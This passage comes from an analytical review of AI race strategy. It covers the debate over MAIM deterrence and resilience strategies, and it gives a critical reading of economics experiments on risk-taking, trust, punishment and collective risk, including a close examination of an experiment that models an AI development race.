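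Inspections could help, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to persuade states to accept them. MIRI's essay calls this circular, because a state cannot credibly threaten to respond to activity it can see only after the threat has led its rival to accept inspections. The essay suggests drawing the line earlier, such as at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. Such a line would be easier to monitor but would also delay many useful kinds of AI.

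### What restraint would earn

Poor monitoring also weakens assurance, because a state that expects false alarms gains less safety by holding back. If each side thinks the other may attack on a mistaken alarm, each has a reason to attack first. Mazarr and his colleagues warned of "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Mazarr argues that Cold War nuclear deterrence was stable because neither side could profit from a first strike, whereas MAIM depends on both sides always being ready to make one.

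Hendrycks and Khoja respond that critics are blaming MAIM for dangers that any race to superintelligence would create. They argue that states would spy on and sabotage each other's projects even if nobody had named the practice, and that agreed rules would at least make it less chaotic. This is a reasonable defence of communication and inspections, but a weaker defence of the threats themselves, since a government can support inspections without announcing that it is prepared to bomb data centres.

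The most useful assurance would be for the state making the threats to stop racing too. Delaney thinks that American leaders would probably escalate if China sabotaged their projects while expanding its own, but might accept a joint slowdown. It would be much harder for the United States, as the leading state, to promise credibly that it would never abuse superintelligence, because the usual international pressures would no longer bind it if it built superintelligence first. To make the promise more credible, Delaney suggests that it could train its AI systems to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments, although he doubts that it would agree to this.

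### Would a faster race be safer?

In her essay in the RAND and Perry World House collection, the political scientist Sarah Kreps thinks the greatest danger comes before AGI, in a long period when governments know that something powerful is coming but can't tell how close their rivals are. This is Jervis's security dilemma, made worse because nobody can count AI capabilities. In her view, faster development would shorten this period, provided that states could follow each other's progress through signs such as published tests and computing use. AGI might then help prevent wars by simulating how a crisis would unfold and showing each government how the other was likely to interpret its actions.

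This argument depends mostly on its proviso of transparency. Transparency would reduce miscalculation at any speed, so it is not clear what haste adds. Kreps also admits that transparency is a prisoner's dilemma, because a state that reveals its progress to a secretive rival may lose ground. A race strengthens the temptation to be secretive. The system that is supposed to reduce tensions would also arrive only at the end of the period she wants to make safer.

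Miles Brundage, who writes in the same collection, thinks that speed is the problem. He expects computers to do almost every economically valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027, unless somebody makes a serious effort to prevent it. He lists four crises that fierce competition makes more likely:

- A "flash war", in which automated military systems escalate before any human can intervene.
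- A preemptive war to stop a rival's AI project.
- A catastrophic biological attack or cyberattack by people who previously lacked the skill.
- Loss of control of an advanced system.

Cold War governments had years to develop hotlines, doctrines and habits of negotiation, but AI can change the strategic situation within weeks or months. An essay in RAND's *Research and Commentary* likewise argues that AGI will not allow the time to adapt that nuclear strategists had.

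Brundage wants states to agree on basic safety and security standards, check that everyone complies, and respond to violations with measures that range from cutting off chips to, in extreme cases, military threats. He distinguishes this from a preemptive strike because the standards would be known in advance. Agreed standards would also solve some of MAIM's problems, because a state would know what it had to do to avoid an attack. A unilateral threat doesn't provide that assurance. But states would first have to reach an agreement.

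### Could superintelligence defeat nuclear weapons?

Most of the reasons for racing, and for attacking a racer, depend on the assumption that whoever comes second will be at the winner's mercy. Hendrycks and colleagues think this could happen even to a nuclear power, if AI revealed the locations of its submarines and launchers or made missile defence reliable.

Fearon thinks that a disarming strike would remain extremely difficult. The attacker would have to find and destroy submarines, bombers, mobile launchers and buried weapons at almost the same moment, using thousands of pieces of equipment in an operation that nobody could rehearse. If an attacker has an independent 99% chance of destroying each of a country's 100 launchers, it has only a 37% chance of destroying them all, and on average one survives. At 99.9%, the chance of destroying them all rises to 90%, which still leaves one chance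 in ten of losing a city or more. The defender can also add decoys much more cheaply than the attacker can identify them.

The failures might not be independent, because a single flaw in the system that sends launch orders could disable everything at once. Fearon answers that states can isolate these systems from outside networks much more strictly than they do now, and that a disabled system would eventually recover. On missile defence, he points out that a country can deliver a nuclear weapon by undersea drone or smuggle one across a border. Russia is already developing an underwater nuclear weapon, partly because it is worried about American missile defences.

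He accepts that AI could have military effects. It could help a country seize territory that its nuclear-armed opponent does not consider vital, and Taiwan is the obvious concern. Countermeasures could also create dangers, such as launch procedures with less human control. But he sees no way for a lead in AI to let one nuclear power conquer another, so he thinks panic about coming second is unjustified.

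If Fearon is right, there is much less reason either to race or to sabotage. But he says he has no considered view on whether AI systems might pursue their own ends, so his argument doesn't address the danger of losing control of them, which MAIM is also supposed to prevent. Leaders also have to believe his argument for it to reduce racing or sabotage. Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist with an essay in the same collection, argues that decisions to attack depend on what leaders expect AI to do, whether or not those expectations are correct.

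### Averting a preventive attack

A preventive attack is one that a state makes now because it expects to be in a worse position later. Mueller says that an AI race will lead to one only if leaders become frightened or ambitious enough to want to attack and then decide that attacking is worth the risk. Leaders who want to attack may still decide against it. Chinese leaders might even prefer to let American companies do the expensive pioneering work, copy the results and put them to use faster, in which case sabotage would destroy something they wanted to steal.

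Mueller describes three ways to avert an attack. A state can protect its projects by hiding, hardening or duplicating them, but this is expensive, and the attacker can choose whichever target remains exposed. It can threaten to retaliate, but that requires knowing who was responsible, which may be impossible after covert sabotage. Or it can reassure its rival, for example by sharing information or technology, so that attacking looks worse than not attacking, though this requires some trust.

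Mazarr combines protection with reassurance in a proposal he calls "Resilient Equilibrium". The United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI development, watch each other closely, and keep pace with each other in AI. They would also make their AI industries, infrastructure and societies better able to withstand attacks and accidents. He expects superintelligence to emerge unevenly through many small advances, so no single moment would offer one side total dominance. A sudden intelligence explosion would weaken his case, since neither side would have time to keep up.

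Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose building American policy around resilience, modelled on the Cold War shift towards forces that could survive a first strike. The United States would make its AI industry harder to cripple and develop ways to counter whatever new weapons AI gave its adversaries. The aim is to avoid disaster whichever state gets to AGI first and to keep the country's options open afterwards, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

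Resilience can make restraint easier by changing what each country stands to gain and lose. In the earlier stag hunt with a 20% risk of catastrophe, a country had to be 44% sure that its rival would hold back before it did so itself. If resilience halves the harm of losing a race that ends safely, the figure falls to 38%. If both countries are resilient, winning is also worth less, because the winner can't dominate the loser as easily. Halving both the gain and the loss lowers the figure to 22%, so reducing the gain from winning does more for cooperation than reducing the harm of losing. Halving both also lowers the risk of catastrophe at which the game stops being a prisoner's dilemma, from 10% to about 5%.

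None of this makes an uncontrolled superintelligence less dangerous, and a country that felt safe enough might take more risks with its own projects. The strategy also conflicts with MAIM. Hendrycks and colleagues want data centres to remain vulnerable, and Hendrycks and Khoja say that a state which fortifies them while refusing to negotiate gives "ample confirmation" of belligerent intentions. Frelinger and Mueller propose that the United States do some of the same fortifying to prevent a war. A Chinese official who saw an American data centre being fortified could not easily tell whether the United States had belligerent intentions or was trying to prevent a war.

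Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, argues for resilience on more competitive grounds. He describes AI competition as partly a marathon, in which countries accumulate the benefits of AI minus the harm from accidents, misuse and disruption. A country that handles these problems well could pull ahead of one that builds better systems but keeps suffering from them. Governments that see the competition this way have a selfish reason to invest in safety, at least against accidents their countries can recover from.

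## Experiments on risk-taking in races

The models and strategies described so far assume that competitors compare payoffs accurately, or at least copy whoever earns the most, but real people may do neither. Economists have tested this since at least the 1980s by paying people to compete in simple games. In July 2026, two researchers published such a game designed as an AI race.

### Gambling from behind

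In economics, a tournament is a contest that pays people by rank. Someone who is behind near the end has little to lose by taking risks, because finishing far behind pays no less than finishing just behind. The leader has more reason to play safe.

How much risk the leader should take also depends on whether its gamble and its rival's would succeed or fail together. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the leader is one point ahead and that a gamble adds or subtracts two points on a coin toss. If only the laggard gambles, it wins half of the time. If both gamble on separate tosses, the laggard wins a quarter of the time. If both bet the same way on the same toss, they gain or lose the same amount and the leader always wins. Nieken and Sliwka (2010) show in *Risk-taking tournaments* that risk-taking in a two-person tournament depends crucially on this correlation and on the size of the lead.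 Their laboratory subjects mostly behaved as the theory predicts. Two AI companies that scale up the same kind of model resemble players betting on the same toss, so the leader may copy its rival's gamble just to protect its lead.

In *Myopic risk-taking in tournaments*, Eriksen and Kvaløy (2012) measured how much more people gamble when they are behind. They gave students at a Norwegian university 100 units of experimental money in each of nine rounds. The students could invest any part of it in a lottery, with a two-thirds chance of losing the investment and a one-third chance of gaining two and a half times that amount. The students competed in groups of three, and only the student with the most money at the end won the prize of 600 kroner (about $108).

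Sixty of these students saw everyone's results after every round. The leaders invested an average of 47 units, and the students who were behind invested 68. Students' positions depended partly on how they had gambled, so Eriksen and Kvaløy also controlled for each student's previous investment, which raised the estimated gap to 41 units. Another 60 students made their choices for three rounds at a time. In the middle three rounds, the leaders in this group invested more than the others, but the difference was not statistically significant. In the last three, the leaders invested 55 units and the others 77. The urge to catch up may therefore be strongest when competitors know the race is about to end, but AI developers don't know when their race will end.

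Competition did not always increase risk-taking. Eriksen and Kvaløy also had 160 students play for their own earnings, without rivals. When students saw results every round, tournament players invested more than those playing alone (60 compared with 49). When they saw results every three rounds, tournament players invested slightly less (55 compared with 59). In the published version of the paper, Eriksen and Kvaløy (2014) more cautiously call the effect of frequent results within tournaments a tendency. AI companies compare benchmark scores with every new release, so they are closer to the students who saw results every round.

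Some of this gambling is plainly a mistake. Eriksen and Kvaløy (2017), in *No Guts, No Glory*, set up tournaments in which the best strategy was to take no risk at all. In the most competitive one, fewer than 10% of subjects took no risk in the first rounds, and most of the others took more risk as the game went on. Subjects took significantly less risk when they weren't told what each round's winner had done, and when there were fewer contestants. One possible reason is that winners have often gambled and been lucky, so people who watch them learn to gamble. Brookins, Brown and Ryvkin (2016), in *Peer Information and Risk-taking under Competitive and Non-competitive Pay Schemes*, likewise found that the effect of competitive pay on risk-taking depends critically on what people know about their peers.

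### Patent races

In a patent race, firms spend money on research and the first to finish gets the patent. Christopher Harris and John Vickers published a model in 1987 in which the race has many stages and the leader spends more than the follower. If the gap becomes wide enough, the leader is practically racing alone. *Racing with Uncertainty* (Zizzo, 2001) tested this model in an experiment and found only limited support for it. Tied competitors invested more as they approached the end, but leaders did not invest more than followers who were fairly close behind, and a widening gap did not leave the leader racing alone. This is some evidence against the hope that a country with a large lead could make its rivals give up.

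Breitmoser, Tan and Zizzo (2010), in *Understanding perpetual R&D races*, studied races with several prizes and no fixed end, which are more like an industry that keeps releasing new models. In most versions, one player tended to become an entrenched leader. In theory, small changes in the rules should determine whether competition lasts, but the subjects changed their strategies much less than the theory predicts. Both experiments measured how much people spend to win, and neither gave players the option of skipping safety work.

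### Overconfident entrants

People may also enter a race because they overrate their chances. Camerer and Lovallo (1999), in *Overconfidence and Excess Entry*, had subjects decide whether to enter a market that was too small for everyone. Entrants were ranked, sometimes by chance and sometimes by a test of skill, and those who ranked high enough made money while the rest lost money. More subjects entered when the ranking depended on skill, and the difference was greatest among those who had volunteered knowing that skill would matter. They seem to have overlooked that their competitors had volunteered for the same reason.

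Founders of AI companies also volunteer to compete, and each may underestimate how many of the others are equally talented. But later market-entry experiments found that too many people entered when the task was easy and too few when it was difficult, because people tend to think they are better than others at easy things and worse at difficult ones. Building AGI is difficult, which would suggest too few entrants, but it may not seem difficult to the people who try.

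Overconfident players may choose less risky strategies once they have entered a competition, according to a theoretical model in *Risk taking and effort provision in tournaments with overconfident players* (Jacober and Santos-Pinto, 2025). A developer that wrongly believes it is winning has less reason to take risks.

### A two-player AI race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han add the speed-safety trade-off to a contest of this kind. Their game is based on several evolutionary models described earlier that Han also co-wrote.

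Fernández Domingos and Han recruited people through Prolific, a website where people do studies for pay. Their main analysis covers 338 participants with an average age of 28, of whom 44% were South African. Each earned £2 plus a bonus of up to £5. Participants played in pairs, with each player taking the role of a company racing for "technological supremacy". The written instructions do not mention AI.

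In every round, both players choose at the same time between safe development, which moves them 1 step forward, and unsafe development, which moves them 1.5 steps. They also earn the small payoffs used in the earlier models. Each player earns 1 if both are safe and 2 if both are unsafe. If only one is unsafe, that player earns 2.4 and the safe player earns 0.6. After each round, they see each other's moves, earnings, progress and accumulated risk. The race lasts at least five rounds. From the fifth round on, it has a 20% chance of ending after each round, so it lasts nine rounds on average. The player who is ahead at the end wins 100, or each gets 50 if they are level.

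Unsafe moves create a risk of a setback that wipes out all of a player's earnings from the race, but only if the player wins or ties. The probability of a setback is then the share of the player's moves that were unsafe, multiplied by the maximum risk, which is set at 10%, 60% or 90%.

For example, suppose that a race lasts nine rounds and the cap is 60%:

- In rounds 1 to 3, player A is unsafe and player B is safe.
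- In rounds 4 to 6, both are unsafe.
- In rounds 7 to 9, both are safe.

A finishes with 12 steps and B with 10.5, so A wins the prize and has 116.2 in total. Six of A's nine moves were unsafe, so its risk of a setback is 6/9 × 60% = 40%, and its expected payoff is 69.7. B made three unsafe moves, and its screen shows a risk of 20%. But that risk doesn't apply because B lost, so B keeps its 10.8.

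If B had been unsafe in the last three rounds while A stayed safe, the two would have tied. The table shows what this would have been worth.

| Cap on risk | A's expected payoff if it wins | B's payoff if it loses | Expected payoff of each if B catches up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 108.5 | 10.8 | 60.7 |
| 60% | 69.7 | 10.8 | 39.0 |
| 90% | 46.5 | 10.8 | 26.0 |

B would therefore gain a lot by catching up at any of the three caps. Even if B could not catch up, unsafe moves would still earn it more in each round, and they would carry no risk because B would lose anyway. A trailing player can therefore have good reasons to be unsafe without fearing falling behind.

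One unsafe move in nine rounds is also enough to beat a player who is always safe. Even at the 90% cap, that move creates only a 10% risk, and it raises the expected payoff from 59 to 99. But two players who are always unsafe at that cap can expect only 6.8 each. Either could have got 16.6 for certain by being safe in the first round, finishing half a step behind and letting the other take the risk. Losing on purpose makes sense here only because the winner's disaster cannot hurt the loser.

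### Two predictions that failed

Fernández Domingos and Han publicly registered their main hypotheses before collecting any data, so that they could not choose them after seeing the results. They predicted that people would act more safely with a cap of 90% than with one of 60%, and that people's general willingness to take risks would affect how often they chose unsafe development.

Neither prediction was correct. Participants chose unsafe development 55.8% of the time when the cap was 60% and 56.4% when it was 90%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. To measure willingness to take risks, the researchers had each participant choose one of six gambles before the race, ranging from a guaranteed 28 units to a coin toss for either 2 or 70. These choices did not predict who would choose unsafe development.

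It is surprising that the cap made no difference, since two players who were always unsafe for nine rounds could expect 27 each at the 60% cap and 7 at the 90% cap. Perhaps both caps already seemed high, or perhaps few participants worked out the odds. The result does not show that people ignore risk altogether, because participants with a cap of 10% were unsafe more often, at 64%. (A figure caption in the paper gives the opposite direction, but the averages and test statistics agree on this one.)

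That comparison is weaker evidence than it seems. Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10% cap after seeing that participants were not behaving as the model predicted. They also ran the three versions in different months with quite different participants. South Africans made up 69% of the group with the 10% cap and 23% of the one with the 60% cap. In regressions that control for nationality, age and sex, the difference between the caps is not statistically significant. At the 10% cap, two players who are always unsafe also do slightly better than two who are always safe (61 compared with 59), so choosing unsafe development there was not necessarily a mistake.

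### Does falling behind drive unsafe choices?

After these failures, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in the data. They ran a logistic regression on 2,888 decisions from the second round onward. This method estimates how much each factor changes the odds of a yes-or-no choice. The figures below come from the fullest of their six specifications unless stated otherwise.

The coefficient on the rival's last move is 0.607 (p = 0.002), which means the odds of an unsafe choice were 83% higher if the rival had just been unsafe (e^0.607 ≈ 1.83). A participant who would choose unsafe development 50% of the time after a safe move by the rival would do so about 65% of the time after an unsafe one. This estimate is for participants whose own last move was safe. The association appears to be stronger for those who had just been unsafe.

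When both players had chosen safely in the previous round, each step ahead in the race lowered the odds of an unsafe choice by 26% (coefficient −0.296, p = 0.048). Adding the other coefficients in the same regression gives the effect in the remaining cases.

| Moves in the previous round | Change in the odds of an unsafe choice for each step ahead |
|---|---|
| Both safe | −26% |
| Participant safe, rival unsafe | −8% |
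| Participant unsafe, rival safe | +19% |
| Both unsafe | +23% |

Participants who had just been unsafe were thus more likely to be unsafe again if they were ahead, the opposite of what the paper's title suggests. Participants were unsafe in 58% of decisions overall, so both players must have been safe in fewer than half of the rounds.

Participants who chose the unsafe option in the first round had about 24% higher odds of choosing it later (coefficient 0.217), but this result falls just short of statistical significance. Fernández Domingos and Han describe the pattern as early momentum, but some participants may have preferred the unsafe option from the start.

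The finding about position is not robust. If the regression leaves out the first move, the coefficient is −0.238 and no longer significant (p = 0.113). If it leaves out the interactions between position and previous moves, the coefficient becomes slightly positive. With six specifications and several coefficients in each, a p-value of 0.048 could easily arise by chance.

The finding about rivals is stronger, but it also depends on the method. Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered a mixed-effects regression, which accounts for differences between pairs in their overall level of unsafe play. In that regression, the coefficient for the rival's last move falls to 0.282 and narrowly misses significance (p = 0.057), as does the one for position (p = 0.064). Part of the apparent response to rivals may therefore be due to some pairs playing more unsafely than others throughout. The regressions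 also leave most of the variation in people's choices unexplained.

The data might understate the effect of falling behind, because a player's position depends on both players' earlier moves. Players who prefer the safe option tend to fall behind those who prefer the unsafe one. If these habits persist, the players who are behind will look cautious even if being behind makes everyone more reckless. Fernández Domingos and Han accept that their results are associations and do not isolate the effect of one round on the next. Experimenters can avoid this problem by deciding who starts ahead, as Kassab and Xie (2025) do in their experiment on research spending, *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*.

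The claim in the title may still be true. Eriksen and Kvaløy's students gambled much more when they were behind, and the payoffs of the AI race give trailing players a strong incentive to do the same. But that evidence comes mostly from elsewhere, and behaviour in the race itself better supports a different claim, that people tend to be unsafe when their rivals are. The conditional strategies in the earlier models would do the same, and people often behave this way in repeated prisoner's dilemma experiments.

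Even if trailing players are more reckless, the experiment can't show whether they are afraid of losing or have worked out that unsafe moves are to their advantage. Fernández Domingos and Han asked participants to explain their choices in writing. Those explanations might help to distinguish the two motives, but they are not part of the data the researchers plan to release.

### What the race leaves out

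The most important omission is a version without competition. All participants had a rival and the same prize to win, so the experiment can't show how much of the unsafe behaviour competition caused. Unsafe moves pay more in every round anyway, so people might choose them nearly as often without a rival. Eriksen and Kvaløy's design can separate the effect of competition from the effect of higher payoffs because some students played alone.

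**Harm to others.** In the experiment, a setback hurt only the player who took the risk. Many people dislike harming strangers, so participants might have been more careful if a setback had also wiped out their rival's earnings. They might also have been less careful, because losing the race would no longer have protected them from a rival's setback, and they would have had less to gain from restraint. The experiment does not show which is more likely.

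**Communication and agreements.** Players saw each other's moves but couldn't talk, make promises or sign agreements. They could punish an unsafe rival only by being unsafe too. A player who wanted a slower race could signal this only by playing safe and risking the prize, and the rival might take that for naivety.

The players were individuals who would never knowingly meet again, competing for a prize worth £2. An AI company has a reputation to lose, and it has a board, investors, lawyers, and employees who may resign over safety. Some of these people would restrain a reckless executive and others would hurry a cautious one, so it is hard to guess whether a company would be safer than the average participant.

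**Uncertainty about the danger.** The screen showed each player's exact risk, which no AI developer knows.

Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge most of these limits, including that the game had no shared harm and that they varied only the private risk. The game is best seen as a test of the models it came from, and its results raise doubts about one of their central assumptions. In the models, private risk strongly affects which strategy succeeds, but in the experiment, raising the cap from 60% to 90% had no visible effect on behaviour.

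### Policies inferred and policies tested

Fernández Domingos and Han conclude that policymakers should reduce competitive pressure and encourage cooperation rather than focus only on the risk to each developer. They suggest transparency, monitoring, coordination and credible commitments to safe development. They also propose experiments on liability, coordinated slowdowns and ways to keep lagging developers from catching up through risky shortcuts.

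The experiment tested none of these policies. It was designed to vary only the cap on private risk. The closest real policy would be one that makes accidents more expensive for the developer responsible, such as strict liability. The result gives some reason to doubt that raising an already high penalty would help. It is weaker evidence about fines for skipping safety tests, because participants faced no certain penalty for an unsafe move.

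Participants saw every move their rival made, which is more transparency than any AI company has, and they still chose unsafe development more than half of the time. But the experiment had no version in which players' moves were hidden, so it can't show whether transparency helped or hurt. If people match what their rivals do, transparency could spread caution as well as recklessness. Eriksen and Kvaløy reduced risk-taking by hiding what winners had done, which suggests that the kind of information matters. Companies may take fewer risks if they learn that a rival has completed its safety tests, but probably not if they learn that a rival won by skipping them.

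The same experiment by Eriksen and Kvaløy modestly supports limiting the number of competitors, because subjects took less risk in smaller tournaments. However, the subjects could harm only themselves, and a regulator would also have to consider the harm each competitor might do to others.

Direct tests of several other policies may follow. The AI race experiment is part of a project that began in 2023 and is described in Teesside University's *An empirical study of safe development behaviours in a rapid AI development*. The project aims to find out how people respond to sanctions for unsafe behaviour, rewards for safe behaviour and safety agreements. Han and colleagues had already studied these measures in their evolutionary models. The most informative experiment would probably let players sign an agreement before the race, since the models predict that developers will choose to sign when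 the risk is high, and testing whether people do would be inexpensive.

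## Experiments on trust, promises and shared catastrophe

The AI race experiment left out agreements and shared harm. Economists and psychologists have studied promises, punishment and shared disasters in other experiments, mostly with students playing for small sums. The students were not developing AI, so applying the results to AI companies or governments always requires inference, sometimes from very different situations.

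### Going first

A developer that slows down before its rivals has to trust them not to take advantage. *Trust, reciprocity, and social history* (Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe, 1995) describes a game that measures trust between two anonymous players, who each start with $10. The first player can send any part of the $10 to the second, and the experimenters triple whatever is sent. The second player then decides how much to send back. They play only once, so a selfish second player would keep everything, and a first player who expected this would send nothing.

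Of the 32 first players, 30 sent something, and the average was $5.16. According to EconPort's summary, they got back about 50 cents less than they had sent, on average. Of the 28 second players whose partners sent more than $1, 12 returned $1 or nothing, and 12 returned more than their partners had sent. Berg and colleagues then showed these results to 28 new pairs. The new first players sent only slightly more but came out $1.10 ahead on average, though with so few pairs this could be luck.

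Johnson and Mislin (2011), in *Trust games*, collected 162 replications with more than 23,000 participants. Ashraf et al. (2006), in *Decomposing Trust and Trustworthiness*, note that many later experiments also found that people who trust lose money on average.

In trust games, strangers trust each other more than selfish players would, but the first players, who send the money, don't profit on average. If AI developers are similar, a company that slows down first should expect some rivals to reciprocate and others to take advantage. A first player can limit the loss by sending only a few dollars, and a company could similarly start with a small, reversible concession, such as delaying one product.

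### Matching what others do

Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001), in *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, studied whether people will cooperate if others do. They put 44 students in Zurich into groups of four and gave each student 20 tokens. Each token put into a common project paid 0.4 tokens to every member of the group, so the group received 1.6 tokens in total but the contributor lost 0.6. If everyone contributed everything, each would have 32 tokens, but each student earned the most by keeping all 20, whatever the others contributed.

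Each student filled in a table stating how much they would contribute for every possible average contribution by the other three. Half of the students were conditional cooperators, who gave more when the others gave more, though most of them gave a little less than the others' average. About 30% gave nothing, regardless of what the others gave. Another 14% roughly matched the others up to 10 tokens and then gave less as the others gave more.

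Fischbacher and colleagues think this explains why contributions fall in almost all public goods experiments with several rounds. For example, a group might have three players who exactly match the others' average contribution and one who never gives anything. If the three start at 12 tokens, each sees the others give an average of 8, so each gives 8 in the next round, then 5.3, then 3.6. Contributions keep falling even though three of the four players were willing to keep cooperating.

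A replication in Russia found a similar share of conditional cooperators but a different mix of other types. FORRT, a project that tracks replications, records its results as mixed. People also change type when the payoffs change. In *Social Preferences and the Variability of Conditional Cooperation* (Baader, Gächter and colleagues, 2022), 138 online workers played eight prisoner's dilemmas in which one player moves after seeing the other's choice. Mutual cooperation always earned each player 500 points, and betraying a cooperator earned either 600 or 800. The share of conditional cooperators ranged from 27% to 48% across the eight games, and more than 70% of participants changed strategy at least once. A second experiment, with 152 students, gave almost the same figures.

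People were less likely to cooperate conditionally when they stood to gain more from betrayal, and more likely to when betrayal would hurt the other player more. If this applies to AI developers, conditional cooperation should become harder to sustain as AGI gets closer and the prize for racing grows. The growing harm to a rival would have the opposite effect, but executives may feel less bad about hurting a competitor than students do about hurting a stranger.

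### Paying to punish

Simon Gächter's review *Conditional Cooperation* (2007) concludes that voluntary cooperation is fragile unless people can communicate, punish free riders or choose whom they interact with. Ernst Fehr and Gächter tested punishment in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (2000). After each round of a public goods game, members of four-person groups saw what the others had contributed and could pay to reduce one another's earnings. In groups that stayed together, contributions rose towards the maximum with punishment and fell without it.

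Players also paid to punish free riders they would not meet again, even though this brought them no later benefit. Angry people often punish even at a cost to themselves, so Schelling's problem of making threats credible may be smaller than it looks.

Punishment has failed in other experiments. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, ran the game in 16 cities. In some cities, players punished generous contributors as well as free riders, and punishment did little to increase cooperation. Nikos Nikiforakis (2008), in *Punishment and Counter-punishment in Public Good Games*, let players retaliate against whoever had punished them. Players then punished free riders less, and contributions fell.

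The United States and China could retaliate against each other's penalties, so Nikiforakis's version is probably the closer comparison. It is also less encouraging than the evolutionary models of AI races, in which punishers never hesitate. In a separate review, Gächter observes that punishment ideally works as a threat that people rarely have to carry out. That requires players to agree in advance on what deserves punishment.

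### What promises are worth

Gary Charness and Martin Dufwenberg's *Promises and Partnership* (2006) tested promises that nobody could enforce. Player A decides whether to enter a partnership with player B. If A stays out, both get $5. If A enters, B can shirk, which gives B $14 and A nothing, or make an effort, which gives B $10 and A a five-in-six chance of $12. If A gets nothing, A can't tell whether B shirked or the effort failed.

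Without messages, 56% of A players entered and 44% of B players chose to make the effort. When B could first send a written message, these figures rose to 74% and 67%. Charness and Dufwenberg attribute the increase to guilt, since people dislike disappointing expectations they have encouraged. B's hidden choice makes the game a useful comparison for AI, because outsiders often can't tell whether a company did careful safety work or was just lucky.

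*Lavish Returns on Cheap Talk* (2007) added messages to the trust game and found that people who give verbal assurances tend to be more trustworthy. Daniel Balliet's meta-analysis, *Communication and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (2010), found that communication greatly increases cooperation, and that talking face to face works much better than writing. This gives some support to private meetings between the heads of AI companies, although competition law may limit what they can agree to. Even if a chief executive feels bound by a promise, a successor who didn't make it may not.

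### One careless player is enough

In a stag hunt, players have no reason to break a promise that they expect others to keep, but cooperation can still fail. In *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (1990), John Van Huyck, Raymond Battalio and Richard Beil had groups of 14 to 16 students each choose a number from 1 to 7. A student's pay rose with the lowest number chosen in the group and fell as the student's own number rose. Each student earned $1.30 if everyone chose 7 and $0.70 if everyone chose 1, but a student who chose 7 when somebody else chose 1 earned only $0.10.

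Everyone choosing 7 is a Nash equilibrium, and all players prefer it to the alternatives. Hardly any of the students chose 1 in the first round, but by the tenth, 72% did. Pairs who played together repeatedly did much better, and most settled on 7.

In larger groups, players need more confidence in each of the others to choose 7. If the only choices are 7 and 1, choosing 7 is better when there is at least a 50% chance that all the others will choose it too. With one partner, a player has to be 50% sure of that partner. With four others who decide independently, the player has to be 84% sure of each (0.84⁴ ≈ 0.5), and with 14 others, 95% sure.

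This is a reasonable comparison for AI if any one developer's system could harm everyone. Five leading companies might then fail to agree on precautions that two of them would have managed, even if all five wanted the same thing. Unlike the students, though, AI companies can talk to each other.

### A disaster that hits everyone

Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues (2008), in *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change*, designed a game about preventing a shared disaster:

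1. Six players each receive €40.
2. In each of ten rounds, every player puts €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund, and everyone then sees the contributions.
3. If the fund reaches €120 by the end, all players keep whatever they have left.
4. If it doesn't, there is a 90%, 50% or 10% chance, depending on the group, that everyone loses all their remaining money.

If every player contributes a fair share of €20, or €2 per round, each keeps €20 for certain. If nobody contributes, each player would keep €4 on average when the risk is 90%, €20 when it is 50% and €36 when it is 10%, so reaching the target is clearly worthwhile only in the 90% version. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026), which has language models play this kind of game, also puts the turning point at a risk of 50%.

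When the risk of loss was 90%, half of the groups reached the target and the rest narrowly missed it. At 50% and 10%, groups generally failed. Groups facing a 10% risk could expect to end up richer by not trying to reach the target, so their failure is not evidence of foolishness or selfishness.

The narrow misses at 90% are more troubling. A player facing that risk should be willing to contribute up to €36 rather than let the fund fall short, because the remaining €4 is as much as the player could expect to have after a failure. But all six players are in this position, so each can hope that somebody else will cover the gap.

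By analogy, developers who think catastrophe is unlikely would be in the 10% version of the game and have no reason to contribute to preventing it. But the analogy understates their reasons for caution, because the players, like the developers in the evolutionary models, can lose only what they have.

### When nobody knows where the danger starts

Milinski's players knew exactly how much they had to contribute. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) tested what happens when players don't know. They put 400 students at the University of Magdeburg into groups of ten, and each student could buy up to 20 chips. The first ten cost €0.10 each and the next ten €1 each. Each chip bought paid €0.05 to every member of the group. If the group bought too few chips, everyone lost €15.

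Suppose first that players know the group needs 150 chips, and that nine of them buy 15 each. If the tenth player stops at 10, she saves €5, but the group falls short and she loses €15, so she buys the other five. She would do the same if the loss were uncertain and could be anything from €10 to €20, because even €10 is twice what she would save.

Now suppose the number of chips needed is equally likely to be anything from 100 to 200. The players do best as a group if each buys 20, which removes the danger. But if nine buy 20 and the tenth stops at 10, she saves €10 and raises the chance of disaster only from 0% to 10%. The added risk costs her €1.50 on average, and she loses another €0.50 because the group has ten fewer chips, so she is €8 better off. If all ten players stop at 10, the group has 100 chips and disaster is certain. Each player then ends up with nothing, instead of the €10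 each would have had if all had bought 20. These amounts exclude a separate €20 that each player received for taking part.

A player who contributes too little causes the disaster if the threshold for it is certain, but only makes it slightly more likely if the threshold is uncertain. Uncertainty about the threshold therefore turns a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma, while uncertainty about the damage leaves it a stag hunt.

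Before buying chips, each student proposed a group target and pledged a personal contribution, but neither was binding. The table shows the average number of chips per group.

| What was uncertain | Proposed | Pledged | Bought | Groups that avoided disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 152 | 147 | 151 | 8 of 10 |
| The damage | 149 | 144 | 156 | 10 of 10 |
| The line | 166 | 158 | 77 | 0 of 10 |
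| Both | 167 | 155 | 80 | 0 of 10 |

Groups that didn't know the line made more ambitious proposals but then bought about half as many chips as the others. Among students who knew the line, 98% bought at least as many chips as they had pledged. Among similar students for whom only the line was uncertain, 82% bought fewer than they had pledged. Two of the groups that knew the line still had a disaster, and in each, one person had bought far fewer chips than pledged.

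Barrett and Dannenberg also found that cautious people behaved much like everyone else, as in the AI race experiment.

### How precisely players must know the line

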